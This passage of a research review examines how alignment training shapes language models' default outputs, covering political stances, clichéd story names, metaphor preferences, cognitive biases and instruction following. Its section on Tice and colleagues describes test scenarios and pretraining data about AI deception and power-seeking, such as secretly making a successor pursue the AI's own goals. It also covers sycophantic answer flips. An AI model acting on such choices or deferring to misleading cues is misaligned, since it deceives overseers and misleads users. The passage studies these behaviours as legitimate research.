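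They also gave the models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions, and collected 30 responses per version. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated at 0.88 with those in their training data. The correlation already existed in most of the base models and persisted through later training. An aligned model that favours environmental protection may therefore have picked up this stance in pretraining.

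### Forced choices and free text

Much of the older evidence about political opinions comes from questionnaires with fixed answers. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes Santurkar and colleagues (2023) among these studies, summarises them as showing that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models mostly land in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, a multiple-choice test, but cautions that this doesn't prove every model has a stable ideological preference.

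In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that the format itself may produce the lean. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, many about contested issues, to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be a right and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The aligned model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and set out arguments for and against.

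According to Tam, the aligned model's text was neutral for all 84 prompts. Most political questionnaires don't allow a neutral answer. They make the model agree or disagree, and its choices may happen to match the positions the test labels progressive.

In free text, alignment training seems to have made this model tend to give balanced answers, much as training on WildChat did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. The lean in questionnaires may still matter, because a model's forced choice is also a default, and some users do ask for a one-word answer. But that lean isn't good evidence of what the model will write when it can discuss both sides.

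Forced-choice questions are particularly unreliable for base models. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model answered "no" all 1,222 times. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55 per cent, with a spread of only 9 points. Counting only the more likely answer each time turned this slight lean into 860 yeses and 362 noes. The aligned version's average was 50 per cent with a spread of 41 points, so its answers depended far more on the question. A base model's slight lean towards "yes" on almost every question doesn't reflect a political position, so subtracting its score from the aligned model's reveals little about how alignment training changed the model's politics.

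Two forced-choice tests can also give different results for the same models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss political questionnaire, with their votes on actual Swiss referenda. The models agreed most with parties on the left on the questionnaire, but with two parties nearer the centre on the referenda.

Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the referenda, about equally often for progressive and conservative proposals. That looks more like reluctance to change anything than a left-wing or right-wing position. The language of the question also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98 per cent of the time, but a Mistral model did so only half the time. Any claim that alignment training moves models to the left should therefore specify the models, the test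 and the language.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

A request for a story leaves a model many more choices than a survey question does. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, giving each model five simple prompts 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 per cent mentioned a lighthouse and 27 per cent had a character called Elias. 88 per cent contained at least one of just 11 words, including "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

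To look for a source, the researchers then compared the stories with 2,700 contemporary novels and with the public training data of OLMo 3. One of the four models was a version of OLMo 3.

| Uses per million words | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
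| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

All three words are far more common in the models' stories than in any of these sources. The post-training data comes closest, but only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3 per cent of the stories used for SFT to 8 per cent for DPO and 11 per cent for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and towards the safest examples that remain.

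These totals may overstate the puzzle. A fan fiction story about a named cartoon character has little bearing on what to write when a request names no character. The most relevant training examples are answers to vague requests, and stories with the 11 words could make up a much larger share of those. Stories with these words do tend to be among the more generic fiction in the dataset.

The study suggests that alignment training is the cause but doesn't establish it, because none of the four models is a base model. Elias is rare in the pretraining data, which suggests that a base model would seldom write about him. If that is true, typicality bias alone can't explain his popularity.

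*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes the Elias study as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. That overstates the result, since Hamilton and Mimno themselves write that the frequency of these stories in the training data can't explain how dominant they are. A direct test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and check whether Elias disappears.

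If the name Elias were banned, another might replace it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied stories by 20 models in four languages and found that when the most common names were banned, the models began to repeat others. The models seem to have an underlying tendency to settle on a few names, and Elias is one of them.

### Calmer stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, provide stronger evidence about alignment because they included a base model. They cut each of a set of human-written stories off at four points and had four checkpoints of OLMo 32B continue them: the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They compared these continuations with the real remainder of each story, using a classifier to label the main emotion of every sentence.

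The stories came from *The New Yorker*, from writing workshops and from a public website. These are the approximate results for *The New Yorker*:

| Share of sentences | Human | Base | Final aligned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and the final model wrote far less. Sadness and warmth changed relatively little after SFT, so alignment training weakened some emotions more than others.

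The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints also received a chat template and an instruction to continue the story. Some of the difference between the base model and the SFT model could come from this change in prompt format. But conflict and surprise kept declining at later stages, where the format stayed the same, so the format is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

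Li and colleagues argue that alignment training doesn't act like a good editor toning down an overexcited draft, partly because the final model ends up further from human writing than the base model was. This holds better for style, where the final model is further from the human authors on their measure, than for emotion, where their figures don't support it. For conflict, the base model is 27 percentage points above the human level and the final model is 12.5 points below it. For surprise and curiosity, the base model is about 12 points from the human level and the final model about 8. For neutral sentences, both are about 16 points away.

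Three other model families changed in the same direction. On *The New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 68 to 39 per cent between the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, from 68 to 35 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 55 to 33 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Alignment training brought all three closer to the human figure of 41 per cent, with Qwen within two points of it. The shift towards calmer stories therefore looks fairly general, but the severe shortage of conflict may be particular to OLMo.

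The final OLMo model also adjusted little to the kind of story it was continuing. Among the human authors, the combined share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 points between the most and least intense of the three collections, compared with 3.3 points in the model's continuations. The opening of a *New Yorker* story contains plenty of clues about how tense the rest should be, but the aligned model mostly returned to its usual level of tension.

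### Problems solved without miracles

Shigemura looked for stories and advice in which supernatural forces, unexplained coincidence or narrative convenience resolve a problem. Shigemura gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, such as a resource shortage or a conflict between people. For each scenario, Shigemura separately asked for a short story and for practical advice, and repeated the whole set five times.

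None of the 300 responses contained such a solution, so the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.2 per cent. In separate trials, the models listed such solutions in 80 to 87 per cent of attempts when Shigemura explicitly asked for them. Shigemura infers from this contrast that the models contain knowledge of such solutions but that their training suppresses them.

The 1.2 per cent limit is less precise than it sounds. Only half of the responses (150) are stories, and the upper limit for stories alone is about 2.5 per cent. The calculation also treats the responses as independent, but each model answered the same prompts five times, and aligned models tend to repeat themselves. A different set of scenarios could easily give a different rate.

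The classification method also makes a result of zero more likely. Shigemura was the only annotator and resolved doubtful cases by counting a solution as causal if it could make sense within the story's logic. Under that rule, a carefully explained spell that ends a drought might not count as a supernatural solution. The models don't avoid the fantastic altogether. One story in Hamilton and Mimno's study, written by a smaller Gemini model, has a lighthouse lit by a piece of captured nebula.

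The listing trials show that the models can name miraculous solutions, but not that they would use one well in a story. Listing examples is a different task from constructing a plot, so the trials are weak evidence of how often such solutions should appear in stories. It is also unclear how often people would write such endings. Many writers regard a sudden divine rescue as a flaw, and a person asked how to meet a deadline would rarely recommend a miracle. If human authors used these solutions in 1 per cent of similar stories, finding none in 150 would not be surprising.

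The experiment therefore provides some evidence of a default in these three assistants but almost none about its cause. Pretraining could also have taught the models that problems in stories usually have ordinary solutions. Li and colleagues' method would suit this question. Researchers could cut off human-written stories just before the problem is resolved, have a base model and its aligned versions finish them, and ask several annotators to classify the endings without knowing who or what wrote them.

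## Does alignment create these priors or bring out what pretraining put there?

Base models, like aligned ones, can favour the metaphor of time as a river. When Fortier and colleagues began a prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87 per cent of its metaphors. They conclude that aligned models give similar answers because of patterns learned in pretraining, which alignment training reveals and amplifies. But some other habits are rare in most base models and become common only after alignment training.

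### Three possible origins

An aligned model may have inherited a default unchanged from its base model, or alignment training may have amplified an existing tendency or created a new one. These three explanations make different predictions.

| Origin of the default | Base model, plain prompt | Base model, prompt that suggests an assistant | Same base model, different alignment data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
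| Inherited | as common as in the aligned model | as common as in the aligned model | little change |
| Amplified | rarer | close to the aligned model | the strength changes, but the favourite usually stays |
| Created | rare or absent | still rare | the trait comes and goes with the data |

Amplification includes traits that a base model shows only in certain roles. On the persona account, for example, alignment training makes rivers common by selecting a character that already favours them. Pretraining linked that character to rivers, but the increase is still alignment-induced because alignment training changed the default.

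It can be hard to tell whether alignment amplified a trait or created it. Suppose a base model uses an image in 0.5 per cent of its answers. A researcher who collects 100 answers has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it. If reward training multiplies the odds of that image by 148, as in the earlier example with a β of 0.1, the image will appear in 43 per cent of answers and look new to a researcher who missed it in the base model.

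*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats a behaviour as elicited if the base model already made it likely, and suggests that many changes in format and style are elicited. The argument is theoretical, so it still takes an experiment to determine whether a particular habit was elicited or created.

### Thirty unrelated metaphors

Fortier and colleagues first looked for the stage at which answers become alike. They gave 100 open-ended requests to checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models and two Tulu 3 models, and collected 50 answers to each. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request was already between 0.71 and 0.81. Later stages raised it by at most 0.04 for the Olmo 3 models, but by 0.08 and 0.10 for the Tulu 3 models. The requests that drew the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still did after later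 stages.

That comparison included no base model, so SFT could have either caused the similarity or revealed it. To find out which, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of general instructions and answers, and added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test or used an image they expected to see for those topics.

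The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. It favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image appeared in 39 per cent of the metaphors on a topic, or 30 per cent without top-p truncation.

These images very probably came from pretraining, since none of them appeared in the training examples. This is slightly uncertain because Claude wrote the 30 metaphors. Although the researchers asked it for creative, non-generic ones, the examples could still have passed on some of an aligned model's preferences along with the format.

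### Adding one example

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether SFT could change which images the model favoured. In separate training runs, they added one metaphor per topic, using an image that the fine-tuned model already favoured, used less often, or never used.

Adding an example with the favourite image raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. With the sixth most common image, the share reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The implausible images used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". None of these became common, even though the training examples used the same request as the test.

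They conclude that SFT can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one. This is too strong, because in their next experiment the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Training made about 14 passes through the data, so the model saw a single example about 14 times and seven copies nearly 100 times.

Seven copies made up about 0.7 per cent of the dataset. If the effect depends on that share, a developer with two million examples would need about 14,000 copies of one metaphor, which no real dataset is likely to contain. But a general taste for safe, pleasant images could easily appear in 0.7 per cent of examples. The experiment tested only individual metaphors, and Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test broad shifts in the SFT data.

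In a repeat of the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, the food images never appeared in the answers, but the old favourites became less common. Going by the published changes, the photograph's share for nostalgia fell from 79 to 32 per cent and the river's share for time from 57 to 39 per cent. Unless this is variation between training runs, a single odd example per topic weakened two strong favourites without replacing them. These figures give some reason to think that more diverse instruction data could help make answers less similar, although Fortier and colleagues suggest it might not directly solve the problem.

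Reinforcement learning seems to depend on the base model in much the same way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that directly changed the base model's distribution. The more probable a response was at the start, the more easily training could teach it, because the model has to produce a response before training can reward it. But a correct reward with enough feedback along the way could teach behaviour that the base model almost never showed.

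### Favourites in base models

If the favourites come from pretraining, base models should have them too. The table compares the most common image in three base models, after the greeting "Sure! Happy to help." and a plain lead-in, with the favourites of the fine-tuned Llama model.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 after the small SFT | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
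| Time | river (87%) | river | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | photograph | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | map | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | compass | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three base models have clear favourites for time, so strong preferences evidently don't require alignment training. But the base model's favourite is a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's. Llama's favourite stayed the same after fine-tuning for only two of the five topics. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which one it expresses.

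Olmo 3 is harder to explain by simple amplification. Its base model preferred to compare time to a thief, but Fortier and colleagues also print one metaphor about time from each aligned checkpoint of the 7B and 32B models, and all six compare it to a river. Six samples are too few to estimate a rate, but they would be surprising if the aligned models still wrote about thieves 85 per cent of the time. If the change is real, alignment training replaced the base model's preferred metaphor, which typicality bias alone can't do.

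The thief metaphor also counts against the idea that SFT mainly strengthens whatever is common in the base model. When prompted with a list of familiar metaphors, base Llama mostly wrote about rivers and thieves, but after the small SFT, "thief" ranked only sixth among metaphors for time. The low-frequency injection test also used "thief", and one example was not enough to make it a favourite again.

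The 87 per cent figure also depends on the prompt. In another test of the time metaphor, apparently with Llama, the researchers varied the three example metaphors placed before the sentence to be completed. When the examples were well known, 82 per cent of answers compared time to a river, but this fell to 27 per cent with less conventional examples, and most answers then used one of 26 other images.

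The apparent effect of alignment training therefore depends on how the base model is prompted. The fully fine-tuned version of Llama wrote about rivers 57 per cent of the time. The base model did so 87 per cent of the time after a greeting and 27 per cent after unusual examples, so fine-tuning appears to have either lowered the rate by 30 points or raised it by 30. Neither prompt is clearly the right substitute for a bare request, since the greeting suggests an assistant and the unusual examples suggest an inventive writer.

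Small cues can also bring out more complex behaviour. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can perform nearly as well as its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning if researchers dictate only the first two tokens of its answer. Certain opening tokens also made a base model refuse safety-related requests more selectively, as its aligned versions do. Reinforcement learning made such openings more likely and mostly changed the first few tokens of the output. For reasoning and refusals, then, training may work partly by making the model start its answer in the right way. This still changes the model's defaults, since the base model seldom starts that way without help.

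Fortier and colleagues studied one kind of request and five topics, and ran their SFT experiments on one base model with about a thousand examples. They didn't trace the favoured images to pretraining text, and their preliminary analysis found that an image's frequency in the corpus doesn't by itself predict which image a model will favour. Pretraining is the likely source of the images, but how it makes one of them dominant is unknown.

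### Changing what models read about AI

Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence that pretraining matters, because they changed the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which AI systems behave either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

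They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. All the models later went through the same alignment training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices: base model | After alignment training | After alignment training, with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
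| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Extra misalignment text throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Extra misalignment text in the last 9% of training | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Extra misalignment text in a short final stage | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Extra alignment text throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The table separates the effect of pretraining data from an alignment-induced prior. The models in the last column had the same alignment training and system prompt, so the differences between them, which reach 34 percentage points, come from pretraining. The alignment-induced part is the change within a row, such as the fall from 45 to 35 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. This change is only a rough estimate of alignment's effect, because the researchers worded the prompts for base and aligned models differently.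 The middle column is a better guide to defaults than the last one, where the system prompt includes an instruction to behave well.

Alignment training roughly halved the gap between the lowest and highest models, from 65 points to 33, so the effect of pretraining was weaker but still large. The training even made the model with extra alignment text slightly worse.

The model that read extra misalignment text throughout pretraining made misaligned choices more often than the ordinary model before alignment training, but much less often afterwards (21 per cent compared with 34 per cent, with the system prompt). This reversal should not have happened if aligned models simply inherited a weaker version of their base model's tendencies. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Misalignment text added only near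 the end of pretraining had the expected effect and left models worse than the ordinary one. The timing therefore seems to matter, but the researchers trained only one model under each condition, so chance differences between runs could also explain some of the results.

How closely the text matches the test also matters. The researchers wrote their synthetic documents about the same scenarios as the questions in the table. On 1,503 other questions, based on a textbook they had not used for the documents, the extra alignment text still reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent. Extra misalignment text present throughout pretraining made no difference on those questions. In a separate comparison, stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well than documents about the tested kinds of scenario.

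These effects may have persisted partly because the safety examples in the alignment training mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI. Alignment data that directly addressed such behaviour might have removed more of the pretraining effect. The personality results are consistent with this, since alignment training removed most of the differences between the models on traits such as narcissism.

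### Swapping the instruction data

Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining data and kept the alignment training the same. Comparing the two influences requires varying both, which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the instruction datasets of two base models, a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and on Flan, a large collection of language tasks. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance in training can also change a model's behaviour.

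They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. In one anchoring test, the model chooses what percentage to allocate to some purpose, either with no prior question or after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score, from −1 to 1, is the normalised difference between the two answers. They represented each model by its list of 32 scores.

Models with the same base had more similar lists than models with the same instruction data. On average, two models with the same base were about 11 per cent closer than two models with different bases. Sharing an instruction dataset brought models only about 4 per cent closer. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on either the Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT dataset.

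Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The models do group more closely by base model than by instruction data, but both groupings are loose and leave much of the variation unexplained. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, the models scored 0.10 when grouped by base model and 0.03 when grouped by instruction data. For answers to individual scenarios, the scores were 0.07 and 0.03, both statistically significant. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the base model's effect includes more than the effect of its pretraining text.

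The scores before fine-tuning complicate the conclusion further. The table shows three biases in the base models and in their original fine-tuned versions, including the certainty effect (preferring a sure outcome over a gamble) and belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is).

| Bias | OLMo: base | OLMo: fine-tuned | T5: base | T5: fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
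| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models showed almost none of these biases before fine-tuning. But after the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores on the first two biases, and most versions of T5 still had positive ones. So fine-tuning brought out a bias, and the base model largely determined its direction.

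Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias", which pretraining creates and fine-tuning makes visible. That fits the results, but it is hard to confirm when the base models score near zero. A model that can't follow the question also scores near zero, and a better prompt might then make its latent bias easy to see. Alternatively, the two base models may have no bias beforehand and learn different things from the same fine-tuning data.

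### Habits that most base models lack

The strongest case that alignment creates new priors comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. The study tested the base and aligned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. The researchers counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

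| Model | Flips: base | Flips: aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, alignment training turned a rare mistake into a common one. This comparison uses counts, and a base model that knows fewer answers has fewer chances to flip, but the researchers also report rates for OLMo 2. Of the questions it answered correctly without a cue, OLMo 2 flipped on 5.3 per cent before SFT and 57.7 per cent after.

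Qwen is a clear exception, since its base model flipped more often than its aligned version. Its developers had used earlier aligned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. The study suggests this as a possible explanation but can't test it. If it is right, Qwen's base model learned an alignment-induced tendency from its pretraining data, and comparing it with its aligned version can't show where the tendency began.

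The researchers also looked for signs that the other four base models had the bias internally without acting on it. They tested whether a base model's activations helped predict which questions its aligned version would flip on, compared with using the question alone. For an explicit suggestion from the user, the activations improved the prediction by 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For five other cues, such as an irrelevant fact or examples with wrong answers, the average improvement was only 0.03. These base models seem to represent a user's suggestion internally even though they rarely follow it, but there is much less evidence that they had anything like the other biases.

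This doesn't quite rule out amplification. The researchers gave base and aligned models identical prompts and didn't try to draw the behaviour out of the base models with an assistant's greeting or a few examples. Fortier and colleagues did try this with metaphors, and it made a large difference. A base model that continues a conversation between a user and a deferential assistant might give in to the user quite often.

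Sycophancy also differs from the other priors in this report because the prompt contains a cue. The study shows how easily a cue sways a model but doesn't measure what the model favours without one. It is relevant mainly as an example of alignment training producing a strong tendency that probably no developer wanted.

### Which traits fit which account

It is useful to check whether post-training changes a model's most likely answer. If post-training only made answers more predictable, each model's top answer would stay the same and should agree with people's choices at least as often as before. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) applies this reasoning to human behaviour, which base models matched better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison.

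The preference for the number 7 fits amplification, because the Llama base models that West and Potts tested already preferred it mildly and the aligned versions chose it far more often. Llama's preference for river and shadow also fits, as do the cognitive biases if Itzhak and colleagues are right that these were already latent in the base models.

Policy stances are the traits most likely to come from pretraining, since Ceron and colleagues found that most of their base models already had stances that matched the training data. The differences between the models that Tice and colleagues trained also came from pretraining, although alignment training weakened them. Alignment training probably leaves few traits completely unchanged.

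Other traits look more like products of alignment. They include flips in response to misleading cues, at least in four of the five model families, and probably Olmo 3's switch from thieves to rivers. The calm stories that Li and colleagues studied don't look like an amplified pretraining tendency either, because OLMo's stories went from having far more conflict than human authors' stories to having far less. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, the same base model took different stances on immigration depending on the alignment data. Elias the lighthouse keeper may also come from alignment, since he is rare in pretraining text, but that is a guess without a test of a base model.

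Cross-tuning could settle the question for metaphors. Researchers could fine-tune the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 on the same instruction data and give both the same request for a metaphor about time. If the models' usual metaphors come from pretraining, Llama should still write about rivers and Olmo about thieves. If both write about rivers, researchers could change the instruction data to find out what in it causes this.

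## How do these priors differ from following instructions, and what overrides them?

A model's default and its response to instructions are separate properties that researchers can measure separately. For example, a model that nearly always compares time to a river can usually write a decent metaphor comparing time to a thief if asked. To measure instruction following, researchers change the instruction, keep everything else the same and record how much the output changes. To measure a prior, they use an instruction that doesn't mention a trait and record how often the trait appears. If they want to attribute the prior to alignment, they also measure it in the base model.

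A model can have a strong default and still follow instructions well. The assistants that Shigemura tested never solved a problem with a miracle on their own, but they listed miraculous solutions in most trials when asked. A base model may instead lack a strong default and write something different every time, yet ignore a bare request.

### How strong does an instruction have to be?

A simple way to combine the two is to treat an instruction like evidence in Bayes' rule:

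odds with the instruction = default odds × the factor by which the instruction shifts them

Suppose a model by default compares time to a river in 98 answers out of 100 and to a thief in the other 2. The odds against the thief are 49 to 1, so an instruction would have to multiply the thief's odds by 49 to make the split even, and by 441 to make the thief appear in 90 per cent of answers.

Suppose a weaker hint favours the thief by 10 to 1. It raises the thief's share from 2 to only 17 per cent with the 98 to 2 default, but from 40 to 87 per cent with a 60 to 40 default. The odds shift tenfold in both cases, but someone who looks only at the final shares might conclude that the model ignored the hint in the first case and followed it in the second. Comparing the odds with and without the hint avoids this mistake.

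The same arithmetic applies to examples. If each example of an unusual image doubles the odds in its favour, one example overturns a 60 to 40 default, but a 98 to 2 default takes six.

Real models need not fit this rule, because the same instruction can shift the odds by different factors for different requests. The instruction "Compare time to a thief" practically determines the image, however strong the default was. A vague instruction may replace one default with another. When Yun and colleagues asked a small Llama model to be creative, its news topics became more varied but its book recommendations became less varied. The rule is still a useful baseline, since a researcher can give the same instruction with many requests and see whether the factor stays about the same when the defaults are strong.

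### Why training mixes the two

A model can learn from supervised fine-tuning examples both how answers depend on requests and what answers look like in general. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the first lesson by fine-tuning two base models on the 1,030 answers in LIMA with all the requests deleted. The models still learned to follow instructions.

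The researchers measured this with AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. They compared each model with a version of the same base model trained on both requests and answers, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean equal quality. They also fine-tuned models on a single narrow task.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
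| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| General answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The base models must already have connected requests with suitable answers. When Hewitt and colleagues gave the Llama base model a request, it rated the real answer as more probable than the answer to another request 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. But it rated other kinds of text as even more probable. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model might continue with a request for a cake recipe. Fine-tuning on answers alone makes all answers more likely, and the model can then use the existing connection to produce the right one.

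The models trained on mathematics show both effects within a single reply. They wrote ordinary answers to most other questions but tended to end them with four hash marks and a number, as every solution in their training data did. The question determined what the answer was about but did not specify how to end it, so the ending came from the training data.

In a further experiment without any training, Hewitt and colleagues combined the Llama base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the end of the text more likely as the answer grew longer, discouraged repeated tokens, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of the rules depends on what the user asked. The combination still won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, and removing any one rule cut this to between 10 and 16 per cent. So a fixed change to a model's defaults can produce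 some instruction following. The researchers print three of the answers and judge all of them coherent but only one good, though they add that many others were more reasonable.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, but Llama's developers may have. As Barbero and colleagues note, developers have since moved more of this data into earlier training, so the same result would be less surprising in a current base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* later reported a similar effect for reasoning.

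Developers can't simply delete the data that causes an unwanted prior, because the same answers also teach the model to follow instructions.

### Defaults that developers intend

Some defaults are deliberate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, contains root-level rules as well as defaults that users or developers can override. The model should follow a default when nobody has given an instruction that covers the same point. OpenAI says it believes these defaults are helpful in many cases but won't suit every user or context.

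According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is a default with less authority than the request. But it should refuse a request for help with making a bomb, because that boundary is a hard rule. OpenAI last updated the document on 18 August 2026. The changes include guidance on false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), whose summary mentions no change to the system of rules and defaults.

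An intended default of this kind has a written description, and a plain request is supposed to override it. But nobody specified that models should describe time as a river, or how hard it should be to get a different metaphor. Both kinds of default can be alignment-induced priors under this report's definition, which depends on what training changed, not on whether anyone wanted the change. You often can't tell from the output alone whether a default was intended. For example, the balanced answers on abortion that Tam found in an aligned Llama model could be a deliberate policy or a habit learned from training examples.

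A written default is only a goal, so researchers still have to test whether the model behaves that way. They need to treat hard rules separately in these tests, because if an instruction doesn't stop a model from refusing, that may only mean that the developer trained it to resist instructions of that kind.

### Examples that pull against a default

People often steer a model with examples instead of instructions. Sometimes the examples only indicate a task the model can already do, such as translation. Other examples contain information the model could not have predicted, such as how a particular person answers survey questions, and the model has to move away from its default to use that information. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability.

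The researchers collected more than 90 tasks that require it from over 40 data sources. In some, the model gets several of one person's answers and predicts the next. In others, it gets numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and predicts what else might come up. They compared the base and aligned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison slightly favoured the aligned models, because the researchers tried three prompt formats with them and kept the best result.

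The aligned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Two of those gains came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what alignment training rewards. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, with examples given in the same way, the aligned models were better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. So they hadn't lost the general ability to use examples, and the problem was specific to examples that should have changed their expectations.

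Much of the problem is overconfidence. After alignment, Gemma's accuracy in predicting answers to the World Values Survey fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent. But its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer) rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because it assigned far too much probability to its guesses. Llama's loss rose much less, from 1.57 to 1.76, so the size of the effect depends on the model family.

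Sorensen and colleagues hypothesise that alignment training may create very strong priors that are hard to override with examples. Their other hypotheses are too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks. The odds rule offers a way to test the first hypothesis. If the aligned model responds normally to each example but starts from a more lopsided default, it should catch up with the base model as the number of examples grows, whereas it won't if it has become less sensitive to examples. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these two cases because they are averages over different numbers of examples.

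The researchers also counted how many different valid answers each model produced. They used 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program can check, and sampled 100 answers per task. The table shows the averages for the three model families and the results of the training method the paper proposes.

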